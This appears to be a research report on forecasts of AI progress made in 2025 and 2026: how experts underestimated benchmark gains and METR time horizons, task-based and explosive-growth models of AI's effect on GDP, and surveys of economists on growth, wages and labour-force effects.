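In August and September 2025 the panel forecast whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous problems in mathematics of which people had solved only one in 25 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports that experts gave this a 10% chance of happening by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. AI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, about a year later, in September 2026, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis made with AI followed in November.

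An event given a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so one surprise doesn't show that 10% was a bad forecast. It does count in favour of panelists who gave higher numbers, because the result was five times as likely according to someone who said 50% as according to someone who said 10%. Some sceptics argued that current AI could apply known techniques but lacked the creativity for problems like these, and that argument now looks weak. Others thought the 2027 and 2030 dates were almost impossible however good AI became, because the prize rules require at least two years between publication and award. A low number therefore didn't always reflect a low opinion of AI.

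Other forecasters were no closer. Benjamin Todd, a panelist who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, put the chance of such a solution by December 2027 at 7%. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) also quotes a result from AI Impacts' 2024 survey, at least part of which is now public. In December 2024, the median estimate among more than 1,000 AI researchers was that AI would solve a problem of this kind in about 2054.

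The panel also underestimated progress on FrontierMath, a set of problems that might each take a doctoral student several days. The median expert expected AI to score 75% by 2030, and the median member of the public expected 50%. According to Todd, the best score had reached 94% by September 2026. In late 2025, the median expert forecast a score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The test had only 15 problems, so a few more correct answers raised the score sharply. GPT-5.2 solved five, while the four best earlier models had each solved one, and together had solved three different problems.

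The panel also forecast METR's measure of how long a task AI can complete. METR gives each model more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software, and estimates how long each would take a human expert. It then fits a curve of roughly this form:

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* ln *t*

Here *p* is the model's chance of success at a task that takes a person time *t*, and *a* and *b* are numbers chosen to fit the curve to the model's results. The 80% time horizon is the value of *t* at which *p* is 0.8. It is much shorter than the 50% horizon, which news reports usually quote. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had a 50% horizon of about 12 hours in early 2026, while as late as April no model had an 80% horizon above about an hour and a half.

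In April and May 2026 the median expert forecast an 80% horizon of 3.4 hours by the end of the year, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the public 3. Anthropic's Mythos preview reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the survey closed. Todd had forecast 6 hours and thought in late October that this was on track. People closer to the subject were also too cautious. Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted in mid-January that the 50% horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026. That already seemed much too conservative by early March, Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*.

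*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November with longer, more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The week is not directly comparable with the panel's three to four hours, because METR changed the tasks and usually gives the 50% horizon as its main figure. But if the 80% horizon had doubled at the same rate since May, it would have passed eight hours in October. The median expert expected it to pass eight hours in 2030, and the median superforecaster in 2028.

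The exact lengths are uncertain. Few of METR's tasks are very long, and the 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short, but that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Some doublings may also be harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI has almost as much difficulty with two-minute tasks as with half-hour ones. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. The panel clearly expected slower progress than METR has measured, but nobody can say precisely how much slower.

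### Whether the errors run one way

Nearly all these errors are underestimates, but checking forecasts early exaggerates the pattern. If AI reaches a milestone by 2026 that was forecast for 2030, we already know the forecast was too slow, but we can't know that a 2030 forecast was too fast until 2030. Forecasts whose dates have passed give a fairer test.

The research group Epoch AI reviewed forecasts that 421 people had made about a year ahead for the end of 2025:

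| Measure | Median forecast | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning problems (human experts = 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench, cybersecurity problems | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 40% | 40.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
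| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

Two of the five benchmark forecasts were almost exactly right, two were too low and one was too high. These forecasters were not typical, since half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 and three-quarters gave more than a 10% chance that it would lead to an extremely bad outcome. So people who already expected very fast progress did not underestimate it by much, and the larger errors came from more cautious groups. Todd finds that company leaders, by contrast, were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen. Events have moved at 70 to 90% of the speed described in *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. Todd chose which forecasts to examine, but he included several of his own that failed.

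On some capabilities, AI researchers in older surveys have a better forecasting record than LEAP's experts. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* reviewed the 32 milestones in AI Impacts' 2016 survey and found that, overall, researchers had got the pace "just right". In the 2023 survey, researchers gave AI at least an even chance of reaching several milestones by 2028, including building a payment-processing website from scratch and downloading and fine-tuning a large language model unaided. Today's agents can very probably do the first. They also seem able to do the second, since RE-Bench includes fine-tuning and the best AI beat the human experts' average score on the benchmark by the end of 2025. If so, both milestones came about two years early. Checking a third, producing a song that people can't distinguish from a popular musician's new work, would require a blind listening test.

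### What capabilities reveal about social effects

Most forecasters underestimated what AI could do, but they were right that it would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment. One explanation is that new capabilities usually take time to have an effect. If that delay is the only reason, AI's social effects should arrive earlier than experts in 2025 expected.

Another explanation is that the tests cover the work AI does best. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a result that a computer can check. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that most jobs are not like this and that AI does substantially worse when people judge its work as a whole. The November update also included tasks that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none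 of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. If much valuable work requires judgement, AI could keep beating forecasts on tests without changing the economy to the same degree.

Revenue is evidence that AI is becoming more useful as well as scoring better on tests, because customers pay for AI that they find useful. Epoch AI's forecasters, who were unusually optimistic about AI, expected only about half of the revenue that came in 2025. Superforecasters on LEAP expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and Todd reports that it had reached $100 billion a year by July. AI use at work also grew faster than most panelists predicted. But $100 billion is less than a thousandth of the world's output, so AI companies can beat every revenue forecast for some time before AI visibly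 affects economic growth.

Forecasts of other social effects have erred in both directions. Epoch AI's forecasters expected about three times too many Americans to name technology as the country's main problem. They gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of its models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks from "medium" to "high", which it did. Underestimating AI's abilities therefore doesn't lead forecasters to consistently overestimate or consistently underestimate its social effects. The panel last rated AI's impact in spring 2026, before AI solved the Millennium Prize problems, so its ratings don't show whether experts expect such mathematical ability to change much outside mathematics.

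Epoch AI's results weaken the case for judging long-range forecasters by their near-term accuracy. People who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 predicted the 2025 benchmarks about as well as people who expected it later. Some of those with later dates also expect AI to improve quickly on benchmarks but think benchmarks are a poor measure of progress towards human-level AI, so another year of test scores will not show which group is right.

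## How economists calculate AI's effect on growth

Economists can calculate AI's effect on the whole economy from estimates of how much work AI will take over and how much money that will save, rather than from surveys of people's overall judgements. Several of the best-known calculations use the same formula, yet their results differ by a factor of ten or more. Other economists think the formula omits the most important effects, and some of their models allow faster growth than any in history.

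### The task-based formula

The formula treats the economy as a long list of tasks, such as reviewing a contract or taking a patient's history. Suppose one task accounts for 2% of all spending and AI makes it 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output for 0.2% less, or about 0.2% more output from the same labour and capital. This rule, Hulten's theorem, lets economists find the gain in total factor productivity (TFP) by adding up the savings on every task. Nobody can measure all those savings one by one, so they multiply four averages:

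TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those tasks worth doing with AI × average saving in labour costs × labour's share of value added

A task counts as exposed if AI could greatly reduce the time it takes. The last term matters because AI saves on wages, which are only part of a task's cost.

Daron Acemoglu of MIT applied this method to AI in *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), which first circulated in 2024. On his figures, if an economy produces $100, $20 of that comes from exposed tasks, and AI is worth using for 23% of them, or $4.60. Labour's share of this is 53.5%, or $2.46, and AI saves 27% of that, or $0.66. So TFP rises by 0.66% over ten years, which adds about 0.07 percentage points a year to growth.

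Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, used the same formula. On their figures $60 comes from exposed tasks, and AI is worth using for half of them, or $30. Labour's share is 57%, or $17.10, and AI saves 40% of that, or $6.84. TFP therefore rises by 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 points a year. The MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* compares the two sets of inputs:

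| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP in exposed tasks | 20% | 60% | 3.0 |
| Exposed tasks worth doing with AI | 23% | 50% | 2.2 |
| Saving in labour costs | 27% | 40% | 1.5 |
| Labour's share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% | about 10 |

No input differs by more than a factor of three, but the differences compound because the inputs are multiplied together. The largest difference is in the share of work exposed to AI. Researchers who rated individual tasks estimated it at about 20%, while others who looked at the abilities each job requires estimated about 60% for the United States. Aghion and Bunel used the higher figure.

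The 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which found that, at the prices of the time, AI was cheaper than people for that share of suitable tasks. Aghion and Bunel assumed that computing costs would fall by 22% a year, which raises the share to about 50% within ten years. If costs halved every year, it would reach about 80%. They have the better argument here, because keeping the share at 23% for a decade means assuming that AI gets no cheaper. But correcting this input alone would raise Acemoglu's total only to 1.4%.

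Both estimates of labour savings rely on a few trials. Acemoglu averaged a trial with analysts (40%) and one with customer-service staff, and left out a third, with programmers (56%), because its task was too narrow. His average of 27% implies that he used a gain of 14% for customer service, which is what that trial found in the first month. Aghion and Bunel used the gain of about 25% at which that trial later settled, and included the programmers, which gives an average of 40%. Their results ranged from 0.07 percentage points a year, with the lowest plausible value for every input, to 1.24 with the highest.

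Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. Annual labour productivity growth rose by 1.3 percentage points in Europe when factories adopted electricity, and by 0.8 points in the United States during the computer boom of 1996 to 2007. Both increases faded, and they expect the increase from AI to fade too once every firm has adopted it. We can't tell from this comparison how large AI's effect will be, because AI may not resemble electricity or computers.

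### The inputs in 2026

The most detailed recent calculation comes from Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. The Anthropic Institute, which is part of Anthropic, published it, and some of the inputs come from records of how people use Claude. The company has a commercial interest in AI seeming important, but the paper includes a scenario close to Acemoglu's estimate and attaches no probability to any of the three:

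| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Fall in cost (natural logarithm) | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| Labour's share of income | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| TFP gain by 2030 | 0.7% | 3.1% | 13.4% |
| GDP gain by 2030 | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to January 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

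Multiplying the four inputs gives TFP gains of 0.72%, 3.2% and 14.4%, close to the full model's results. The definitions differ slightly from Acemoglu's. The second input is the share of the work that people or firms actually do with AI, whether or not using it for more would be profitable. The third is a logarithm, so 0.30 means that each worker or machine produces 35% more for the same cost, and 0.80 means 2.2 times as much. The gains build up over six years from 2024, so even the modest scenario reaches Acemoglu's ten-year total four years sooner.

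Evidence on exposure has changed most. The task ratings behind the 20% figure were based on what GPT-4 could do, whereas the best models today can finish software projects that take a person a week. Korinek and colleagues start from a measure of actual use. In late 2025, people were using Claude for a significant amount of work on tasks that make up about 14% of the economy's working time, even with tasks counted at half weight where AI only assists. In cognitive occupations (management, professional, sales and office jobs), the figure was 22%. If people already use AI for 14%, the share AI could speed up is very probably well above 20%.

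Adoption is harder to measure. A US Census Bureau survey found that 18% of firms used AI in late 2025, and that these firms employed 32% of workers. Most of these firms use AI for only a few tasks, and not every time they do those tasks, so Korinek and colleagues put the share of affected work done with AI at 10% in mid-2026. This figure is a judgement, and the estimated effect on growth is proportional to it.

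They estimate the savings from trials and from results at leading firms, which suggest that AI makes people about 35% to 57% more productive (a logarithmic gain of 0.30 to 0.45). An estimate from conversations with Claude is far higher at 1.6, which would make people five times as productive. The trials deserve more weight because people probably bring Claude the tasks where it helps most. *AI Economics* (2026) compares Acemoglu's estimate with another based on Claude's usage data, which comes to between 0.7 and 1.8 percentage points of growth a year. People's choice of tasks may also explain why that estimate is so high.

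With the mid-2026 values, the formula gives 0.6 × 0.14 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.25%, or 0.38% with the higher saving. By this rough calculation, AI has already produced two-fifths to three-fifths of the gain Acemoglu expected over ten years, so his estimate looks too low unless adoption soon stalls. A gain of 0.25% over about two years is far too small to stand out in national statistics, which fits the lack of any visible effect so far.

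### Effects outside the formula

The formula can't produce very fast growth, however capable AI becomes. Suppose AI could do every task and labour costs fell to zero. With Aghion and Bunel's value for labour's share, the formula would give a gain of 57%, or about 4.6% a year for ten years. But an economy that can do the same work at 43% of the cost can produce 2.3 times as much, a gain of 133%. Hulten's theorem is an approximation for small changes, so its small estimates are informative only if AI's effects are in fact small.

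The formula also omits new tasks. Korinek and colleagues cite earlier work that found new kinds of human work appeared about as fast as machines took over old ones between 1947 and 1987, but only about half as fast over the next thirty years. Their model includes new tasks, but only as a way for income to return to workers. The calculation leaves out the value of entirely new products and services, so the estimates of output are too low.

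AI may affect growth most by speeding up research, because faster discovery can raise output again every year, whereas cheaper contract reviews raise it only once. Aghion and Bunel left this effect out of their estimate because they could not quantify it. They mention a system that has proposed millions of possible new materials, which people would still have to test.

Korinek and colleagues do include research in their model, and find that it adds surprisingly little by 2030. The economy spends a given share of GDP on research, so it does more research as it gets richer. In the extreme scenario, the research budget is about a third larger by 2030. But new ideas get harder to find, and a 1% increase in research eventually raises the stock of ideas by only about 0.35%. The larger budget would therefore raise the stock by about 10% in the long run, but this takes decades, and the gain by 2030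 is only 0.6%.

This result depends on the simplifying assumption that new ideas in the model never lead to better AI. Korinek and colleagues instead set AI's rate of improvement in each scenario, and they say their estimate of the research effect is probably a lower bound. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, more than one outside reviewer agreed.

### The argument for explosive growth

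*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023) describes how AI could make the economy grow much faster. An economy that produces more can build more machines, but not more workers, and extra machines are of limited use without people to operate them. Growth today therefore depends mainly on making workers more productive, which has happened at about 2% a year. If machines could do all the work, including building more machines, the number of workers would no longer limit growth.

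In that case output is *Y* = *AK*, where *K* is the stock of machines and *A* is how much each unit produces in a year. If people invest a share *s* of output and a share δ of the machines wears out each year, the economy grows at the rate

*g* = *sA* − δ

A technical note by Coefficient Giving gives the example of *A* = 0.5, meaning two dollars' worth of machines produce a dollar of output a year. If people invested 40% of output and 5% of machines wore out each year, growth would be 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 15% a year. If research made machines twice as productive, doubling *A*, growth would rise to 35% a year. If machines also did the research, *A* would keep rising, and growth would accelerate for as long as that continued.

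Trammell and Korinek find that automating production would greatly accelerate growth under almost any standard assumptions. Automating research alone might not, because research may have limits of its own. They also argue that if machines that can do everything are possible at some price, however high, wages will eventually rise enough to make them worth building, so full automation doesn't require a breakthrough that makes machines cheap.

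Trammell and Korinek answer the common objection that land, energy and minerals would run out by noting that natural resources account for less than 5% of income and that humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy in the sunlight that reaches the Earth. A fixed resource would still prevent growth from accelerating forever. In their model with land, output grows at the rate of technological progress divided by the share of income that doesn't go to capital. That share is about 67% today, so technological progress of 1% a year produces growth of 1.5% a year. With full automation and a 5% share for land, the same progress would produce growth of 20% a year, enough to double the economy every four years despite the fixed supply of land.

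After reviewing the arguments on both sides in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) gave roughly even odds of explosive growth by 2100 if AI that can broadly replace human labour is developed, as Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) report in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Regulation, physical limits and difficulty in getting AI to do what people want could all prevent such growth. Developing AI that can replace labour this broadly is a demanding condition, because it includes physical work. Someone who thinks there is a 60% chance of developing such AI this century would put the overall odds of explosive growth at about 30%.

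### The bottleneck reply

Economists who doubt the explosion accept most of this reasoning about full automation but question how soon the last tasks will go. Suppose a product takes nine hours of work that AI can do and one hour that only people can do:

| Speed of AI's part | AI's part (hours) | People's part (hours) | Total (hours) | People's share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As before | 9 | 1 | 10 | 10% |
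| 10 times faster | 0.9 | 1 | 1.9 | 53% |
| 100 times faster | 0.09 | 1 | 1.09 | 92% |
| 1,000 times faster | 0.009 | 1 | 1.009 | 99% |

The first tenfold improvement multiplies the speed of production by 5.3, the second by 1.7, and the third by only 1.08. However good AI becomes, output per hour can't rise more than tenfold. If every hour costs the same, the slow work's share of the cost rises from 10% to nearly 100%.

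Computers are a real example. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones saying that a desktop computer today has about 100 million times the power of the best machines of the early 1970s. Yet American growth stayed near 2% a year. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones argues that growth will accelerate only once AI has removed the vast majority of these "weak links".

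The limit in the table is less firm than it looks, because the table assumes that people can never substitute what AI produces for what only people can do. Economists measure how easily one can replace the other by the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is zero in the table. If a share *h* of spending goes to tasks that only people can do and everything else becomes free, output can rise by at most a factor of (1/*h*)^(1/(1−σ)), provided workers can move into the remaining tasks. With *h* = 10%, the limit is 10 when σ is 0 but 100 when σ is 0.5, the value Korinek and colleagues use. At σ = 1 there is no limit. Published estimates of σ range from below one to above one, so the strength of the bottleneck is much less certain than its existence. An economy 100 times as large would be a greater change than most people have in mind when they call AI transformative.

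Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, tried to estimate how fast the bottlenecks will disappear. They found that 87% of American productivity growth in private business since 1950 would not have happened if machines had stayed confined to the tasks they did then. They then simulated the future. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, the model's equations produce infinite income around 2060. (Physical limits would intervene before then.)

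In both simulations, automation leads to new ideas, which lead to more automation, so this feedback alone doesn't guarantee an early explosion. The numbers are uncertain. Jones and Tonetti call the paper preliminary, and they asked ChatGPT to identify which tasks machines had taken over in each year, which they call a "heroic measurement".

Economists disagree mainly about whether anything essential will remain for people to do, and for how long. Past machines each did a few things, while an AI that can learn any job, with equally capable robots, could keep removing bottlenecks as they appear. But some limits come from what customers want rather than what machines can do. Trammell and Korinek mention childcare, sport, the arts and religious services, where people may continue to prefer a human.

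AI could be dangerous even if growth stays slow. Jones points out that weak links may delay AI's benefits but make its dangers arrive sooner, because damage to one essential part of a system can make the whole system fail. An AI that is superhuman only at programming, for example, might barely affect GDP but still help someone attack the financial system.

### The extreme scenario

Korinek and colleagues reach 15.4% growth without such an explosion. In their extreme scenario, AI does 30% of all work in the economy by January 2030, including nearly half of cognitive work. It more than doubles productivity where it is used. In 90% of cases it replaces the worker instead of assisting, and no new tasks appear for people.

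The savings raise TFP by 13.4%, in line with the formula. Automated work also requires computers and other equipment, which raises the return on capital from 6.5% to 8.3%, so investors supply more capital. By 2030 the capital stock is 56% larger than it would be without AI. Higher productivity adds roughly 13 percentage points to GDP and the extra capital adds roughly 21, while unemployment subtracts roughly 5. Overall, GDP is about a third higher than it would be without AI.

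In the model, AI's reach and adoption follow S-shaped curves that start slowly and then steepen, so most of the gain comes after 2027. Growth averages about 10% a year from mid-2026 and reaches 15.4% only in the final year. It would eventually slow again, because the amount of cognitive work is finite and the model includes no robots to take over physical work.

Workers as a whole gain almost nothing from this boom. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45% while GDP rises by a third, so total labour income ends up only 0.5% higher than it would have been without AI. Income from capital is 81% higher. The effects on different workers also vary widely:

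| Compared with no AI, 2030 | Cognitive workers | All other workers | Everyone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wages | −11.5% | +33.6% | +9.7% |
| Unemployment rate (without AI) | 17.9% (2.9%) | | 11.9% (3.8%) |

Electricians and nurses' aides earn more because a richer economy wants more of their work and few people can quickly learn to do it. Cognitive workers lose their jobs faster than they can retrain. How quickly wages adjust determines whether they suffer mainly from lower pay or from unemployment. With fully flexible wages, their pay falls by 42% and only 2.6% are unemployed. With very rigid wages, their pay rises by 2.8% but 24% are unemployed.

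Even the rise in average wages depends on the assumption that investors respond strongly to higher returns. If the supply of capital responded only a third as much, average wages would be 9.2% lower than without AI, while an unlimited response would make them 30% higher. For their main scenario, Korinek and colleagues chose a stronger response than five years of saving at historical rates would suggest, because investors from all over the world finance data centres, which take only a year or two to build.

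Some economists who reviewed the paper regarded the extreme scenario as a thought experiment, and some doubted that the occupations most exposed to AI would shrink at all. Others thought the modest scenario was already too conservative given the data. In the extreme scenario, the government could keep cognitive workers' total income as high as it would have been without AI through transfers of about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined. Everyone else would still be more than 20% better off. But no government has ever compensated workers on that scale for a change in technology.

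## What economists forecast and where they disagree

Researchers can also ask economists what they expect without tying them to one model. In the most detailed survey of this kind, conducted between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues questioned 69 economists, 52 people working in the AI industry or on AI policy ("AI experts"), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. All the forecasts are for the United States.

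The survey took eight hours on average, and the economists and AI experts earned $100 an hour for taking part. Such a long survey puts people off, and only about 2.5% of the invited experts are in the final sample. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those invited, and only two came from the list of well-known economists, such as Nobel prize winners. Weighting the answers by experience and region made little difference to the main results.

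### Three scenarios for 2030

Respondents read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, much like those in LEAP's first round:

| | Slow | Moderate | Rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Software | Does half of the freelance jobs that take a person a day | Does almost all freelance jobs that take five days | Beats every freelance engineer |
| Research | Reviews literature like a capable doctoral student | Runs partly autonomous laboratories that quickly improve solar cells | Finishes years of research in months or days |
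| Other mental work | Tops up an online grocery order | Writes good novels and fills complex business roles | Writes prize-winning books and runs a firm like a competent chief executive |
| Physical work | Unloads dishwashers in some homes | Washes dishes as fast as a person; drives a taxi anywhere people can drive | Helps in any home or factory in the world |

The scenarios describe what AI can do, whether or not anyone uses it. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do today.

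By December 2026, with four years still to go, AI was well past the slow scenario in software. The best models could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. But METR's main measure requires success only half the time, so AI had not quite reached the moderate scenario, which requires it to do almost all such jobs as reliably as a person. AI was much further behind in physical work, where no robotaxi could yet go everywhere a person can drive.

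On average, economists gave the slow scenario 39%, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. The other groups answered similarly, giving moderate and rapid progress a combined 55% to 62%. The 39% for slow progress now looks too high for mental work, although judges who weigh robots heavily might still choose the slow scenario in 2030.

### What they expect for the economy

Each respondent gave an unconditional forecast, which weighs all the scenarios together, and conditional forecasts, which assume that one of them comes true. The median economist's answers were:

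| | Recent value | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDP growth per year | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Labour's share of output | 55.5% | 54.3% | 52.0% | 50.0% | 45.0% |
| Wealth held by the richest tenth | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

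The growth rates are averages over two five-year periods, 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. Labour force participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one.

The unconditional forecasts are close to present trends but more optimistic than most other forecasts. Karger and colleagues compared the 2.5% forecast for 2025–2029 with nine from government agencies, international bodies and private firms, eight of which were between 1.9% and 2.1%.

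Growth of 3.5% in the rapid scenario would be a large change by ordinary standards, making the economy of 2050 about 25% larger than the unconditional forecast implies. Economists expect 55% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 in the rapid scenario, compared with 59.2% in the slow one, a difference of roughly 10 million people. Yet they expect unemployment of only 6% in the rapid scenario, because people who give up looking for work no longer count as unemployed.

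All these changes have precedents. According to Karger and colleagues, the richest tenth last held 80% of American wealth in 1939, and labor force participation was last below 60% in the 1960s, when far fewer women had paid jobs. Economists were also very unsure. In the rapid scenario, the median economist saw an 80% chance that growth in the late 2040s would be between 1% and 7%.

AI experts expected more, with a median of 5.3% for the same period, but this is still well below the 15.4% in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario and far below the roughly 30% that some writers on explosive growth discuss. The two studies also differ on which jobs would be lost. In the extreme scenario the losses fall on cognitive workers, whereas the surveyed economists expected rapid progress to leave white-collar jobs at about a fifth of the labour force in 2050 and cut blue-collar jobs to 8%. Robots probably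 explain much of this difference, since the survey's rapid scenario includes very capable ones and Korinek and colleagues' model includes none.

Other polls of economists have asked vaguer questions. In October 2026 the Financial Times published a survey of 94 economists in Asia, Europe and the United States. According to 冷眸 (2026), in *AI经济增长的赢家，可能不只有中美*, 54% expected AI to significantly increase growth and productivity in many or nearly all G20 economies over the next decade. Most did not expect lasting mass unemployment, though some feared that developing countries with poor infrastructure would fall further behind. In a World Economic Forum poll that Business Report (2026) covered in January, about four in five chief economists expected "meaningful" productivity improvements in the United States and China within two years. Neither "significant" nor "meaningful" was defined with a number,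 so economists who expect an extra 0.3 points of growth a year and those who expect an extra 3 could both have said yes. The Clark Center, which regularly polls prominent American economists, found that they agreed AI will raise productivity but were mostly uncertain by how much.

### How large AI progress fits with ordinary growth

It may seem odd to give a 61% chance to AI that can do a programmer's week of work, or better, and then forecast growth of 2.5%. The arithmetic is consistent, however. The median economist expected growth of 2.0% in the slow scenario, 2.6% in the moderate one and 3.3% in the rapid one up to 2030. Weighting these by the average probabilities gives

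0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5%

The forecast is low because economists think that even the most capable AI would add little more than a percentage point to growth in this period. If they ruled out the slow scenario and moved its 39% probability to the moderate one, their forecast would rise only to 2.7%. LEAP's results are consistent with this. In February 2026 its panel gave rapid progress a higher probability than these respondents had, but its economic forecasts were much the same.

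The most common reason economists gave was the slow diffusion of technology from invention into ordinary use. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. Even in the rapid scenario, in which AI surpasses people at most mental work, the median economist expected it to assist with only 24% of working hours in 2030. Economists also mentioned an ageing population, lower immigration, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power plants and data centres.

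Evidence from Anthropic gives some support to the idea of bottlenecks. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August the company's AI agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Code per person and sales per representative went up, but human attention became the bottleneck. Even non-technical staff would have needed half their working week to read everything their agents produced. If six times as many agent hours don't produce six times the output at a company that has built its work around AI, other firms should expect smaller gains.

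Slow diffusion is a good explanation for the low growth forecast for 2030. That forecast covers five years of growth ending a year before the date of the scenarios, so rapid AI would have had little time to affect growth. Slow diffusion is a weaker explanation for the late 2040s. By then firms would have had at least fifteen years to adopt the AI of 2030 and its successors, and the median economist expected AI to assist with 62% of working hours in 2050. Growth of only 3.5% would require strong and lasting bottlenecks, or other problems that cancel most of the gain from AI. Some economists mentioned war, social unrest and existential risk as things that could slow growth.

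Another possibility is that respondents relied too heavily on historical data, which the survey displayed prominently next to each question. Karger and colleagues accept that displaying the data may have lowered the forecasts. Respondents with the highest growth forecasts tended to base them on what AI might discover, and expected scientific breakthroughs to outweigh the obstacles.

### Whether experts disagree about AI or about its effects

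Someone who expects 2% growth and someone who expects 10% might disagree about how good AI will become, or about what good AI would do to an economy. The difference matters for policy because better tests of AI would help settle only the first disagreement. Cunningham (2025) concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, optimists and sceptics have similar beliefs about how fast firms adopt AI and how easily it can replace people, but disagree about how capable it will be. Karger and colleagues quote Cunningham but reached the opposite conclusion.

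Their method splits up the variance of the forecasts, which is the average squared distance from the mean. For example, two forecasters, Anna and Ben, might both expect growth of 2% without rapid AI progress and 4% with it. Anna gives rapid progress a 10% chance and Ben gives it 50%. Anna's expected growth is 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 4 = 2.2%, and Ben's is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 3%. They agree about growth in each scenario and disagree only about how likely rapid progress is. Their forecasts are each 0.4 percentage points from the average, so this disagreement contributes a variance of 0.4² = 0.16.

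Now suppose that Anna and Ben both give rapid progress a 30% chance and still expect 2% without it, but Anna expects 3% with it and Ben expects 7%. They agree on how likely rapid progress is but disagree about its effects. Their forecasts for the rapid scenario are each 2 points from the average, so the variance is 4. The scenario has a 30% chance, so this disagreement contributes 0.3 × 4 = 1.2.

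Real forecasters are also unsure of their own answers. Anna may not know which scenario will happen, and may think growth in the rapid scenario could be anywhere from 1% to 6%. This makes four sources of variance in all. Karger and colleagues estimated each of them by fitting a probability distribution to every respondent's low, middle and high forecasts, comparing the rapid scenario with the other two combined. For economists, the shares were:

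| Source of variance | GDP growth, 2030 | GDP growth, 2050 | Participation, 2050 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each person's uncertainty about growth or participation within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about what happens within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

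Most of the variance in the forecasts comes from each forecaster's own uncertainty. For growth in 2030, disagreement about AI's effects accounts for about 98% of the variance that comes from disagreement between forecasters (16.1 out of 16.4).

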